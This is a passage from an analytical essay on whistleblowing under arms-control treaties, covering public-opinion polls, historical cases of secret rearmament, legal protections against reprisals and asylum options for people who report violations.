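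Rotblat was also optimistic about people's willingness to report violations. He thought they dread nuclear war so much that they would do their utmost to prevent anything that might lead to one. As evidence, he cited the poll that Evan, a sociologist, had designed for Melman 35 years earlier.

### What people said they would do

Interviewers from the American Institute of Public Opinion, George Gallup's polling organisation, and its foreign affiliates questioned people in five countries between 7 and 13 March 1958. The newspaper *Yomiuri* did the same in Japan later that month. Evan's chapter in Melman's book gives three main questions:

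- whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would make sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles;
- whether they favoured making it each person's duty to report secret attempts to make these weapons;
- whether they would themselves report to the organisation's local office if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

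| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall from each question to the next, because each asks more of respondents. It did in four of the countries, but in the United States it rose, and at least one American in ten must have said they would report to an organisation that they had not favoured setting up. The Americans' comments suggest why. Many who opposed the organisation said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, whereas those who would report talked about obeying the law, with remarks such as "If it's a law, it's a citizen's duty to report".

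Evan also put the questions to two groups in New York whose views he expected to differ. Among 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, 97 percent favoured inspection and 84 percent would report a violation. Among 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation, only 53 percent favoured inspection, but 59 percent would report a violation. So a legal duty might persuade some people who care little for disarmament. In all six countries, people who were more worried about nuclear war were also more willing to report.

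Across the six countries, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of everyone else, and Rotblat concluded that they were the key group for citizen reporting. But the poll included only 51 scientists and engineers, compared with 3,578 other people. Evan also combined the figures for all six countries, so if most of the 51 were Americans, much of the gap could come from their nationality, because 80 percent of all Americans said they would report. The 51 were also scientists and engineers in general, whereas the ones who matter would have passed the vetting for a secret weapons programme.

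Rotblat described the poll too favorably in other ways. He wrote that the samples matched each country's population by age and sex, and that men and women gave similar answers. But only 61 of the 250 Indians polled were women, and 44 percent of those women said they would report a violation, compared with 69 percent of the men. The Japanese sample had too few older people, and 43 percent of its members were college graduates. The American and British samples were much more representative.

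Portnoy pointed out a more serious flaw, the word "someone". Evan understood that a duty to report might mean giving evidence against a friend, a neighbour or one's own government, but the question's wording did not make this clear. An American who said yes in 1958 might have been picturing a communist cell with a bomb, and a West German might have been thinking of old Nazis. Reporting people like that is ordinary good citizenship, and willingness to do it is very little evidence of whether the same person would report a programme run by their own defence ministry. The question also left out what might happen to people who reported.

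Evan was cautious about using the answers to predict behaviour. People tend to act on opinions that are strong and important to them, and he suspected that these opinions were fairly weak, because most of those interviewed had probably never thought about reporting an arms violation before. But he also argued that the answers reflected a real commitment to peace, and that a treaty might increase support, because people often come to support a law after it is passed. Melman added that even if only half of these people acted as they said they would, opposition to secret arming would still be massive.

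For large projects, the answers could be much less reliable than that and still be encouraging. Half of the British sample said they would report. If only one in 250 of those people did, *q* would be 0.002, which would give an 86 percent chance of exposing a secret that 1,000 people share. But shared fear or careful selection could reduce the true figure to almost nothing, and the poll can't rule this out.

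The sociologist Johan Galtung surveyed Norwegians in 1964 and got a similar result, in a study he later reprinted in *Essays in Peace Research*. Portnoy reports that an overwhelming percentage favoured inspection by the people and were willing to take part, though he gives no figures. Norway was not a very demanding test, because it had no nuclear weapons and few Norwegians can have seriously imagined having to report their own government for hiding some.

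Nobody had comparable figures for the Soviet Union. Melman doubted that a poll there would mean much, and thought inspectors would get almost no help from the public unless conditions changed. Portnoy saw no reason to assume that Soviet citizens would be less willing than others to report violations, and cited writers who thought an autocratic system might lead more people to report than a free one would. He also noted that the Soviet Union had a strong tradition of involving ordinary citizens in law enforcement. But that tradition trained people to report their neighbours to the state, which is nearly the opposite of what the treaty would need.

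### Weimar Germany and Palestine

The two cases of secret arming that Melman studied are much less encouraging than the polls. They show how people acted when a great deal was at stake, while polls record only what people say when nothing is.

Melman found the same three conditions behind both. A core of men were willing to make personal sacrifices for a cause. They had the support of a large part of the population and of a government or something close to one. And they learned to make their work look ordinary. In Germany, for instance, they hid some weapons in hollow walls and kept others in what he called a "floating inventory", packed in crates and sent endlessly from one railway station to another. Many railway clerks must have handled those crates, but most probably didn't know there were weapons inside.

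Palestine is the clearer example of silence. The Haganah's system lasted for about twenty years and included workshops, stores, transport and research. Suppose that 3,000 people knew enough to give part of it away, and that each independently had a 0.002 probability of reporting. The chance that nobody reported would have been about one in 400. Yet the leaders Melman consulted knew of no proven informer. Even if they missed a few, either each person must have been very unlikely to report, or people's willingness to report must have depended almost entirely on influences they shared. The Jewish population was loyal to its own shadow government and regarded the British as foreign rulers.

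Germany is more complicated, because part of the population opposed the secret arming and some Germans exposed it, at the risk of prosecution. But the inspectors were badly placed to hear from them. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) explains that nearly seven months passed between the signing of the Treaty of Versailles and its entry into force in January 1920, during which hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands with no inspectors there to prevent it. Once the inspectors started work, they were conspicuous. *Hidden Arms in Germany*, an inspector's own account, describes officers of five nations setting out from Berlin each morning in their various uniforms, while crowds gathered to stare and news of their coming reached the factories before they did. A worker who stopped to talk to them would have been seen doing it. After a few months they changed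 into civilian clothes.

The Allies still learned quite a lot. A press report from the 1920s, *Germany's Rifle Stores*, says the Allied commission accused Germany of hiding war stores and training soldiers in secret. Another, *Automatic Explosion Threat*, summarises the commission's complaints that the government, army officers and factory officials had obstructed its inspections. But the Allies also kept some information about German arms secret, and the commission's later findings did not reach the public for years. According to *Germany's Obligations*, vital parts of its report stayed secret from 1927 until a Belgian senator got them published.

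The last control commission closed in January 1927. The League of Nations was supposed to take over, but Burns and Urquidi found that it never carried out an inspection in Germany and that nobody asked for one. When Walter Kreiser's article on the secret air force appeared two years after the commission closed, there was no inspectorate left in Germany that he could have written to instead. The German case therefore doesn't prove that insiders would ignore a working inspectorate that asked for their help. Burns and Urquidi also warn that the evidence on German compliance is "fragmentary and often unreliable", so any estimate of how many people knew would be largely guesswork.

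Melman thought that public support on the scale found in the 1958 poll could have frustrated the secret arming in both places. This seems too hopeful. If a poll had asked the Jews of Palestine whether they would report secret weapons to the British, presumably very few would have said yes, and the answers that matter are those of people in their position.

The better reply is that both populations lived under restrictions imposed by others. Portnoy quotes a later volume of the Burns study, on agreements made between the two world wars, which concluded that states violated the agreements others had imposed on them but largely kept the ones they had negotiated. People who regard a treaty as their own might also be more willing to report violations of it. This is plausible, and probably the best reason to expect more help than the Allies or the British got. But a government that has decided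 to cheat will tell its engineers that the other side cheated first, and if they believe it, they may behave much as the Haganah's workers did.

### Later cases

The best test would be to list the secret weapons programmes since 1945 and count those that insiders exposed. Neither Portnoy nor Rotblat offered such a list. It would be hard to compile fairly, because it would leave out programmes that nobody ever exposed and so overstate how often insiders report them.

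The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Vanunu's disclosures show that a single technician can reveal a great deal about a nuclear weapons programme. But he spoke in 1986, when the Israeli reactor at Dimona had been running for more than twenty years. He was also not reporting a treaty violation, because Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Rotblat also cited the disclosures from Iraq as proof that the IAEA's safeguards were inadequate. The disclosures came after Iraq had lost the 1991 war and had to accept much more intrusive inspections, so they are weak evidence of what Iraqis would have reported unprompted. He still thought a treaty could work in a country like Saddam Hussein's Iraq, because the inspectorate would have offices there and would need only a few genuine reports to start an investigation.

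The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the hardest case for the manpower argument. It employed tens of thousands of people and continued after the Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. With that many insiders, the formula would predict a report almost immediately. Yet Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, did not defect to Britain and describe it in detail until 1989. The convention had no inspectorate that could have received his report.

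## A duty to report and a ban on punishment

Even if the 1972 convention had created an inspectorate, a Soviet scientist who wrote to it about the biological weapons programme would have been committing a serious crime. A treaty can try to change this in four ways, which the proposals often run together:

- *A liberty to report.* No law forbids the engineer to write to the inspectorate. The state does not have to help her, and it may still lose her letter. Szilard's 1945 plan to revoke the espionage laws for technical secrets would have created a liberty.
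- *A right to report.* The state must also stay out of her way. It has to deliver the letter, and it may not punish her for sending it.
- *A duty to report.* Silence is an offence, as in Bohn's scheme.
- *A reward.* She gains something by reporting, but her legal position does not change. She could earn a million dollars and still be guilty of treason.

A duty to report can leave someone who knows of a violation worse off than no clause at all, even though it looks like the strongest of these clauses. If parliament makes it a crime to conceal a violation but forgets to amend the secrecy laws, she breaks one law by reporting and another by staying silent. The right to report, which Rotblat paired with the duty, would prevent this conflict.

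### From the treaty to the courtroom

When a government ratifies a treaty, it makes a promise to other governments. Weiss calls the rule that states must keep such promises in good faith the bedrock of treaty law. But an engineer on trial at home needs a rule that her own judge will apply. British courts need an act of Parliament before they can apply a treaty, and French courts do not. American courts apply only some treaties directly, depending on how specific the treaty is or, Weiss remarks, perhaps on who sits on the Supreme Court. Drafters can therefore help the engineer by being specific, because a judge can apply a ban on punishing anyone for informing the inspectorate but can do very little with a request that states take appropriate measures.

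The next obstacle is criminal law. Portnoy noted that both superpowers had laws that severely punished people for divulging national security information. A parliament would have to amend such laws, most simply by adding an exception for reports to the inspectorate, and do the same for treason laws, official oaths and employment contracts. It could also reverse these changes later. American courts follow a later statute over an earlier treaty, so Congress could remove the protection without leaving the treaty. Congress would do this in public, where the inspectorate could object, whereas a secret instruction to prosecutors would be much harder to notice.

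Portnoy doubted that even repeal would be enough, because people would still fear informal reprisals and their neighbours' contempt. He thought this was especially true in the Soviet Union, where the Communist Party's internal discipline stood above state law, so a party member could lose her position without a prosecutor's involvement.

Rotblat was more hopeful. He thought parliaments would only be backing what their governments had already agreed, and was surprised that nobody had done it before. He suggested putting a reporting clause into every new treaty to see whether states would accept it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, was an obvious place to try. It requires states to make violations a crime under their own law, which is half of Bohn's scheme, but it creates no duty to report violations and gives no protection to people who report them.

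### Making silence a crime

The other half of Bohn's scheme makes it a crime to keep quiet about a violation. This has a parallel in American law, under which someone who owes allegiance to the United States and conceals knowledge of treason against it can go to prison for up to seven years.

A duty to report is hard to enforce because the government would have to prosecute people for keeping its own secret. Suppose the engineer thinks that reporting carries a 30 percent chance of a ten-year sentence, which is an expected three years in prison. If she stays silent, she risks a two-year sentence but has only a 1 percent chance of being prosecuted, so her expected sentence is about a week. The expected penalty for silence would have to be about 150 times as large to match the risk of speaking. The duty would matter more if she expected the government to fall, or if the violators were a rogue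 agency that ministers wanted to catch.

These numbers support Portnoy's objection that people who face contradictory policies will do nothing. A manager's order to an employee is specific, and he will know tomorrow whether she has obeyed it, while the reporting law is general and she may have seen it on a poster. Doing nothing also takes no courage, and she can even regard it as loyal if she thinks her country had good reasons to cheat.

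But contradictory orders cause trouble for the violators too. Portnoy argued that a public campaign for reporting would damage morale within the government and confuse officials about the government's real policy. If television programmes urge machinists to report secret work, a colonel recruiting them for it has to convince each of them that his order is genuine. Some may ask for the order in writing. Portnoy quotes the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who thought the main purpose of such a campaign was to commit the governments that ran it, making it harder for them to cheat.

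This makes the publicity requirement the better part of Bohn's scheme. It would reduce the number of willing accomplices even if no court ever convicted anyone of failing to report a violation. But a government could meet the requirement with a notice in an official gazette or a broadcast at three in the morning, so the treaty would have to specify how much publicity is enough. Portnoy suggested letting each government veto the inspectorate's messages to its population, to keep out any ideology other than arms control. A cheating government could use the same veto to block useful messages as well.

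Bohn's penalty for inadequate publicity is also too blunt. If a few missing advertisements amount to a *major* violation, other governments have to either treat them as seriously as a hidden missile or ignore them, and they would probably ignore them. A complaint followed by more inspections would be a more believable threat.

A duty to report would work better if inspectors questioned people directly. RAND's proposal to look for evidence of violations in what people know suggests a way to do this. If an inspector asks everyone in the plant what they have been making, the engineer has to either answer or lie. Her interview also doesn't single her out, since her colleagues are interviewed too. The government would still know who had spoken to inspectors, and could rehearse the answers with them beforehand. Portnoy considered regular questioning of scientists a greater intrusion on sovereignty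 than the job required. Unlike a duty to volunteer information, however, such questioning does address his own objection.

Bohn's crime of silence would also deter people who are slow to decide whether to report. If the engineer keeps quiet for six months and then reports, her report is evidence that she broke the law for six months. Speaking becomes more dangerous the longer she waits. Any treaty that makes silence a crime should therefore excuse people who report late, as the Model Convention may excuse violators who confess.

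### Paying for reports

A reward gives the engineer a reason to report even if nobody would prosecute her for silence. Under the refundable version of Szilard's plan, an honest government should lose nothing in the long run. A government that cheats loses its million dollars (more than $10 million in today's money), but the main penalty is exposure, since that sum is trivial compared with the cost of a weapons programme.

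A simple example illustrates Rotblat's fear of false reports. Suppose a machinist has a hunch with a 1 percent chance of being right, and a correct report earns $1 million. If he faces no penalty for being wrong, reporting the hunch is worth $10,000 to him on average, and many other people would have the same incentive. Rotblat's proposed penalties for deliberately false information would not deter him, because he is guessing rather than lying.

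Szilard's refund might deter a machinist from making a false report if the machinist had to pay it, but Rotblat's summary leaves open who would pay. The same rule would also frighten an honest engineer. If inspectors arrived after the weapons had been moved, she might have to repay a million dollars that she had already spent on a house. It would be better to pay the reward only after the inspectorate confirms the report, and to cover her living costs in the meantime. Rotblat conceded that a reward might sometimes be useful, so he and Szilard were closer than they first appear.

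Portnoy had a more practical doubt, finding it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward against the wishes of a hostile government. If the engineer stays in her country, sudden wealth will identify her. A reward also makes it easy for the prosecutor to argue that she sold her country, and jurors may believe it. Money is therefore most useful to reporters who leave the country.

### Loyalty to country and to mankind

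Rotblat relied on moral obligation instead, though he knew that many people would feel obliged to keep quiet. He began by explaining that every group needs loyalty to survive and so treats disloyalty as shameful, a taboo that bullies exploit. Children do not tell on their brothers and sisters, pupils do not tell tales at school, and a trade unionist who exposes unfair practices may find that nobody will speak to him.

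People can also be loyal to a family, a town, a profession and a country at once, and in Rotblat's view a new loyalty usually extends the old ones without replacing them. He argued that loyalty to the larger group comes first because that group can give all its members greater security. He considered mankind the most important group now that nuclear war threatens the whole species. He thought people would instantly forget their national differences if Martians attacked, and that a danger of our own making should unite us just as well. He wanted scientists, who already worked across borders, to help spread this loyalty to everyone else.

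The argument is weakest on security. Mankind has no equivalent of a country's army, courts and, usually, pensions. If the engineer's report leads her country to give up ten hidden bombs, and a rival keeps ten, no army of mankind will defend her. By Rotblat's test, loyalty to mankind should come first only once some international body can protect people. He partly allowed for this by assuming a stronger United Nations that could enforce peace. That is a very large assumption, and without it a decent person could reasonably decide to keep her country's secret.

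Rotblat also underestimated people's loyalty to smaller groups. Many people would put their children before their country, let alone before mankind, and a government that wants to silence them will threaten their children.

Portnoy's approach requires less of people. He thought they would be most likely to report violations if they saw the treaty as good for their country and themselves, because patriotism would then lead them to speak up. On this view, the engineer is holding her country to a promise it made for its own benefit, which doesn't require any new feeling about mankind. But she has to be right about her country's interests, and her government will say that it is the better judge of them.

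### What counts as punishment

Prison is the simplest punishment to forbid, because a court has to name the offence. The indirect penalties that Clark and Sohn also banned are harder to pin down. The main candidates are:

- Dismissal, demotion or transfer to a distant post, which Clark and Sohn's clause leaves open to private employers.
- Loss of a security clearance, which ends a weapons engineer's career without anyone having to dismiss her. It is hard to challenge. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a civil service appeals board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance.
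- Pressure on relatives, such as a husband who loses his licence to practise medicine. The clause forbids penalising the person who supplied the information, and a government could argue that it has penalised somebody else. "Indirectly" probably covers this, but a drafter should name relatives and leave no doubt.

Three treaties already forbid or discourage reprisals of this kind. Their wording shows what states have been willing to sign, although none is an arms treaty.

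The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (2002) lets a UN subcommittee visit prisons and talk to the people inside. Under Article 15, no authority or official shall "order, apply, permit or tolerate any sanction" against anyone for giving the subcommittee information, "whether true or false". The word "tolerate" covers a guard who punishes a prisoner by letting other prisoners beat him. Protecting false statements is bold but sensible, because otherwise guards could call any complaint false and punish it. This wording would protect the engineer who mistakes a weather rocket for a missile, but also someone who made the whole story up.

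The Aarhus Convention (1998), which most European countries have joined, gives the public rights to environmental information, a say in decisions and access to courts. Under Article 3(8), people who use these rights "shall not be penalized, persecuted or harassed in any way for their involvement".

The UN Convention against Corruption (2003) offers the weakest protection of these treaties. Article 33 requires each state only to "consider" measures against "any unjustified treatment" of people who report corruption to the competent authorities "in good faith and on reasonable grounds". A government that considers such measures and decides against them has complied with the article.

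| Treaty | What a state must do about reprisals | False or mistaken reports | International help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture protocol, Article 15 | Forbid, and not tolerate, any sanction | Protected | The subcommittee can take up reprisals with the government |
| Aarhus Convention, Article 3(8) | Ensure that nobody suffers them | Not mentioned | Compliance Committee and Special Rapporteur |
| Corruption convention, Article 33 | Consider protection | Protected if made in good faith and on reasonable grounds | No body that hears individual complaints |

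Nearly every state has joined the corruption convention, but only about half as many have joined the torture protocol. This is partly because the protocol also opens prisons to foreign inspectors, but states do seem more willing to promise to consider a measure than to commit to it. None of the three treaties was written for military secrets, and the Aarhus Convention lets governments withhold information if releasing it would harm national defence.

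### Proving the motive

A government that punishes a reporter will rarely admit why. Weber (2022), in *Are climate activists protected by the Aarhus Convention?*, describes how the convention's Compliance Committee, a panel that hears complaints from the public, has dealt with this. The Committee finds a breach when four conditions hold:

1. The person was using rights in conformity with the convention.
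2. Someone penalised, persecuted or harassed them.
3. This happened because they had used those rights.
4. The state has not provided full redress.

The third condition is normally the hardest to prove. The Committee borrows from European case law on discrimination and asks the complainant only for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to make the claim credible at first sight. The state then has to show that the harmful act had nothing to do with the person's activism. If the engineer wrote to the inspectorate in March and lost her clearance in May, the government would have to show that the loss had nothing to do with her letter.

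This is much fairer than expecting her to find the minister's memo. But the government may reply that its reasons are secret, as it can about almost anything involving clearances. The tribunal would then need either the power to see the evidence in private or a rule that an unexplained reprisal counts against the state.

A reporter who has stayed anonymous must reveal herself to use the protection, because she has to show that she reported, and probably that the government knew. If the government had only suspected her before, her complaint confirms the suspicion. The guarantee is therefore most useful to people whose identities are already known.

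The Committee has interpreted harassment broadly. In a case about a power line in Lithuania, state security officers had contacted members of an environmental group, and the Committee held that even one telephone call could count as harassment. It found Spain in breach after a mayor insulted a group's members in the mass media. It also accepts that a state can be responsible for the actions of private companies if it took no steps to prevent them. The Committee has been more cautious about legal costs. When a British group lost a case about an airport and had to pay £39,454 in costs, the Committee held that pursuing costs could amount to penalisation but did not find that it had in this case.

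Weber also argues that if the convention protected only lawful behaviour, a state could outlaw whatever it disliked and say that the protection no longer applied. She is discussing climate protesters who break the law, but the same problem would arise for people who report secret weapons. If a country's secrecy act made their reports illegal, a treaty that protected only "lawful reports" would protect nobody there.

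### What happens after a breach

Police in Belarus detained opponents of a planned nuclear power station at Ostrovets. An earlier complaint failed because the evidence was not strong enough. On a later complaint, the Committee found that Belarus had broken Article 3(8), notably by arresting three activists in July 2012, and recommended training for the police. Belarus did not follow the recommendations, and in August 2021 its Supreme Court dissolved Ecohome, the group that had brought the complaints. According to the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, Belarus refused to commit to reinstating the group, and the parties then held the convention's first formal vote on a compliance decision. Belarus withdrew from the convention the following year.

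In October 2021, the parties also agreed to appoint someone who could act faster than a committee. The UN Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders (2024) describes the role as protecting people who face persecution, penalisation or harassment, or an imminent threat of it. Michel Forst, who holds the post, had received 95 complaints by September 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur documents complaints and regional threats against environmental defenders*. He can write to governments, speak publicly, observe trials, visit countries and refer cases to the Committee. The Committee had examined the clause in depth only six times before then, so 95 complaints in just over three years suggests that people had needed a quicker option.

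The parties re-elected Forst in November 2025 by 41 votes to 1, but his post is poorly funded. The Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records that the convention had only about $20,000 available for 2026, and that the secretariat might have to stop supporting some of the convention's work, starting with the rapid response scheme that Forst runs. The parties had just declined to replace voluntary contributions with a recommended or compulsory scale. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg add that, at midnight before the meeting opened, the EU introduced substantial changes to the draft decision on protecting environmental defenders. They read the events of that week as an attempt by some parties to weaken mechanisms that had exposed their conduct.

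An arms treaty should require more than compensation. Under the Aarhus approach, a state that punishes someone and then provides full redress has not committed a breach. That may be acceptable to the person punished, but others in the plant will have seen the punishment, and a rich government might consider their silence worth the compensation.

Portnoy proposed a more useful consequence, treating the suppression of reporters as evidence that the government is breaking the arms agreement itself. If the government arrests the engineer, inspectors visit her plant, so the arrest draws attention to what the government wants to hide. The drawback is that honest governments also arrest real spies and would resent an inspection every time. But they could accept one at little risk, unlike a government with hidden missiles.

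### Carl von Ossietzky

The Weimar prosecutions show that making a treaty part of national law may do little to protect people who report violations of it. Germany enacted the Treaty of Versailles as a statute in July 1919, and its new constitution left the treaty's provisions unaffected. The secret air force was therefore illegal under German law, as well as under the treaty, when *Die Weltbühne*, the weekly that Ossietzky edited, published Kreiser's article about it.

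The supreme court still convicted both men in November 1931, after a closed trial, under a 1914 law on betraying military secrets. The defence pointed out that much of the information had already come up in a Reichstag committee. When Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to reopen the case in 1992, it restated the earlier court's principle that an illegal activity could still be a secret, and that a citizen who wanted the law enforced had to go to the competent German authorities, not to foreign governments. But people in those authorities knew that the army was breaking the treaty, so reporting it to them was unlikely to achieve much.

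Ossietzky lacked a law that expressly permitted disclosure. The ban on the weapons did not provide that permission, and the Model Convention is right to deal with the ban and the permission separately. Even that draft would not clearly have protected him, because it covers information given to the Agency or a National Authority, and he had published his in a magazine. A treaty could protect publication as a last resort, when the inspectorate is out of reach or has not acted. A 2019 EU directive does this for employees who report many ordinary breaches of EU law, but leaves national security to the member states.

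Kreiser left for France, but Ossietzky stayed and went to prison in May 1932. He came out under an amnesty that December, and the Nazis arrested him again in February 1933. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 after years in concentration camps, and died in 1938, still under guard. Any immunity the Weimar Republic might have granted him would have done little to protect him once the Nazis were in power.

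### Vil Mirzayanov

Mirzayanov, a chemist, worked for more than 25 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents. For part of that time his job was to prevent foreign spies from detecting traces of its work, so he knew well what instruments could find. In October 1991 he published a first warning in a Moscow newspaper, and in January 1992 the institute dismissed him. That September he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a powerful new nerve agent while the government was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The article did not give the formula of the agent, which belonged to the group now known as Novichok.

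Security officers arrested him in October 1992, and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets. The lists that defined those secrets were also secret. This became a problem for the prosecution after December 1993, when Russia adopted a constitution that forbids applying unpublished rules that affect citizens' rights. He refused to take part in a closed trial in January 1994, and the court sent him back to jail for several weeks. In March the prosecutors dropped the case for lack of a crime.

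He won after 17 months, but he had been jailed twice and had lost his career. A clause that forbids *penalising* people who report violations might not have prevented this, because a government can say that an investigation is not a penalty. The Model Convention's ban on arresting, prosecuting or trying them is better because it would have applied from the first day.

Both texts would also have failed him because they protect people who report violations, and in 1992 there was no Chemical Weapons Convention to violate. It had not yet opened for signature and did not enter into force until 1997. The period before a treaty takes effect is when a state has most reason to hide a stockpile or a new weapon, and when an insider's warning can still change what the treaty covers. The convention forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but its members did not add Novichok agents to its lists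 of specific chemicals until 2019. That was 27 years after the article in *Moscow News* and a year after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury.

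## Asylum and resettlement for reporters and their families

Mirzayanov moved to the United States in the mid-1990s, after the prosecutors had dropped his case. A reporter whose government still wants to punish her would have to leave in much worse conditions, and probably with a husband and children. Four legal terms cover the protection she might get:

- *Territorial asylum* is protection that a state gives a foreigner on its own soil. The engineer reaches Norway, and Norway lets her stay.
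- *Diplomatic asylum* is shelter in an embassy or similar building inside the country she is fleeing. It lasts only as long as she stays in the building.
- *Non-refoulement*, from the French for driving back, is the rule that a state may not send a person to a country where they face persecution. It does not oblige any state to go and fetch her.
- *Resettlement* means moving her and her family to another country with a lasting right to live there.

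### What refugee law offers a reporter

The 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 protocol bind about 150 states. They define a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. Reporting a treaty violation is not one of these grounds, so the engineer would have to argue that her government wants to punish her for a political opinion. The government would reply that it wants to punish her for giving away secrets, which is a crime almost everywhere.

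Courts have accepted that exposing corruption can count as expressing a political opinion in asylum claims. In *Klinko* (2000), a Canadian appeal court held that a Ukrainian businessman had expressed a political opinion by complaining about corrupt officials. An American appeals court said much the same that year in *Grava*, about a Filipino customs officer who had exposed his superiors. People who report violations need not have joined a party or made a speech, because their government may treat them as political enemies whatever they think.

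But corruption is the easier case, because an official who has a complainant beaten up is breaking the law himself, while a prosecutor who charges the engineer is enforcing a statute that applies to everyone. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, distinguishes persecution from punishment for an ordinary crime in its handbook for officials who decide asylum claims. For political offences, UNHCR tells them to consider the applicant's opinions and motives, what she did, why the state is prosecuting her, and the law it is using.

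Much therefore depends on how her country would treat her. If it would try her in open court, with a lawyer of her choice, and imprison her for two years, as it would anyone who leaked a tank design, an asylum official would probably call that ordinary prosecution. If a closed court would give her twenty years, and the police had already threatened her husband, she would have a good claim. So refugee law does least for reporters from countries with decent courts, although two years in prison may be enough to deter someone from reporting.

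She can also argue by analogy with soldiers. Under the UNHCR handbook, punishing a deserter can amount to persecution if the international community has condemned the military action he refused to join. A state that jails people for exposing a weapon it has banned by treaty is in a similar position. Deserters have found this kind of persecution hard to prove. André Shepherd, an American helicopter mechanic who left his unit rather than return to Iraq, asked Germany for asylum in 2008. The EU's Court of Justice set strict conditions for such claims in 2015, and a German court rejected his the following year.

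A reporter's own work could also count against her. The Refugee Convention excludes people who have committed certain serious crimes, and it lets a state send back a refugee whom it reasonably regards as a danger to its security. Someone who has spent ten years working on nerve agents might well worry officials. The separate ban on returning anyone to face torture has no such exceptions.

The biggest limit is that a refugee is by definition outside her own country, so the engineer has no claim while she is at home, however much danger she is in. In 2004 Britain's highest court held that British officers at Prague airport had not broken the convention by stopping Czech Roma from flying to Britain, because the Roma had not yet left their country. Going to an embassy does not help much either. In 2016 a Syrian couple with two children asked the Belgian embassy in Beirut for visas to claim asylum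 in Belgium. Belgium refused, and the European Court of Human Rights held in 2020 that the family had never been within Belgium's jurisdiction. People who are already abroad, such as an engineer at a conference or an AI researcher on a work visa, can claim asylum where they are, but only against being returned to their own country.

A treaty guarantee could improve on nearly all of this:

| Question | Refugee Convention | What an arms treaty could promise |
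|---|---|---|
| When does protection start? | When she is outside her country | When she makes her report |
| What must she show? | A well-founded fear of persecution for one of five reasons | That she informed the inspectorate and is in danger |
| Must anyone admit her? | No, but a state she reaches may not send her back to persecution | Yes, states that have agreed in advance |
| Is her family included? | The definition covers individuals; national law decides the rest | Yes, by name |
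| Does past weapons work count against her? | It may | Not if she reports it |
| Can she stay for good? | States should ease naturalisation "as far as possible" | Yes, with the right to work from the first day |

### Through the office door

Szilard wanted the inspectorate to have offices in capitals like the engineer's. In his scheme, as Portnoy summarises it, a reporter could walk in with his family, make a deposition and receive asylum. Melman wanted anyone who reported secret arms production to receive the inspectorate's protection automatically, possibly including temporary security on the spot and help in moving between countries. Automatic protection would matter a lot to the engineer, because nobody at the front desk would have to decide first whether her story was good enough.

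The police may not follow a reporter and her family into the inspectorate's office without its consent if the inspectorate is part of the UN, whose premises are inviolable under a 1946 convention, or if its treaty copies that rule. In Iraq in 2003, ten UN security officers guarded the weapons inspectors' Baghdad offices around the clock, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). That many guards can stop a burglar, but they can't stop an army. The police also may not need to enter, because they can stand across the street and photograph everyone who goes in, and a family of four with suitcases is easy to spot.

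Sheltering reporters on an international organization's premises might also break its agreement with the host government. In 1947 the UN agreed with the United States not to let its New York headquarters become a refuge for people avoiding arrest. Other host governments would presumably want the same assurance, so the arms treaty would have to make an exception for reporters.

A reporter's family cannot live in the office, even if the office is safe. In April 1992 soldiers stopped Najibullah, who had just lost power as president of Afghanistan, on his way to a UN plane waiting at Kabul airport. He took refuge in a UN compound. His wife and daughters had already reached India. Afghanistan's new rulers left the compound alone for more than four years but would not let him leave the country. When the Taliban captured Kabul in September 1996, they dragged him out and killed him.

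### The Asylum case

The engineer's family now needs someone to declare that they deserve protection, and they need the government to let them leave the country. The International Court of Justice dealt with both questions in the *Asylum Case* (1950), although that case concerned asylum in an embassy.

After a military rebellion in Peru in October 1948, the authorities prosecuted the opposition leader Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre for directing it. On 3 January 1949 he took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia declared him a political refugee and asked Peru for a safe-conduct, a guarantee of safe passage out of the country. Peru refused, and the two governments took the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

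The Court ruled by fourteen votes to two that Colombia could not decide on its own, in a way that bound Peru, what kind of offence the man sheltering in its embassy had committed. It reasoned that asylum in an embassy removes a person from the jurisdiction of the local courts, whereas asylum on a state's own soil does not infringe the sovereignty of the country he left.

The Court also held, by fifteen votes to one, that Peru did not have to grant a safe-conduct. Under the 1928 Havana Convention, an embassy could insist on one only if the local government had first demanded that the refugee leave. Latin American governments had often let such refugees go anyway, but the Court attributed this to convenience and politics rather than legal obligation.

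Finally, the Court found by ten votes to six that Colombia should not have granted asylum at all. It held that asylum was for urgent danger, such as a violent mob, and not for avoiding a regular trial. It accepted that the charge of rebellion was political, but the asylum seeker would also have needed to show that arbitrary action had replaced the rule of law. This was a demanding standard, since the Court found it unmet even though a military junta had taken power three weeks after the rebellion and Peru was under a state of siege when he entered the embassy.

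This reasoning would give the engineer little protection. Her government could call her a spy whatever the inspectorate called her, refuse to let her leave, and say that a properly conducted treason trial was no reason to shelter her.

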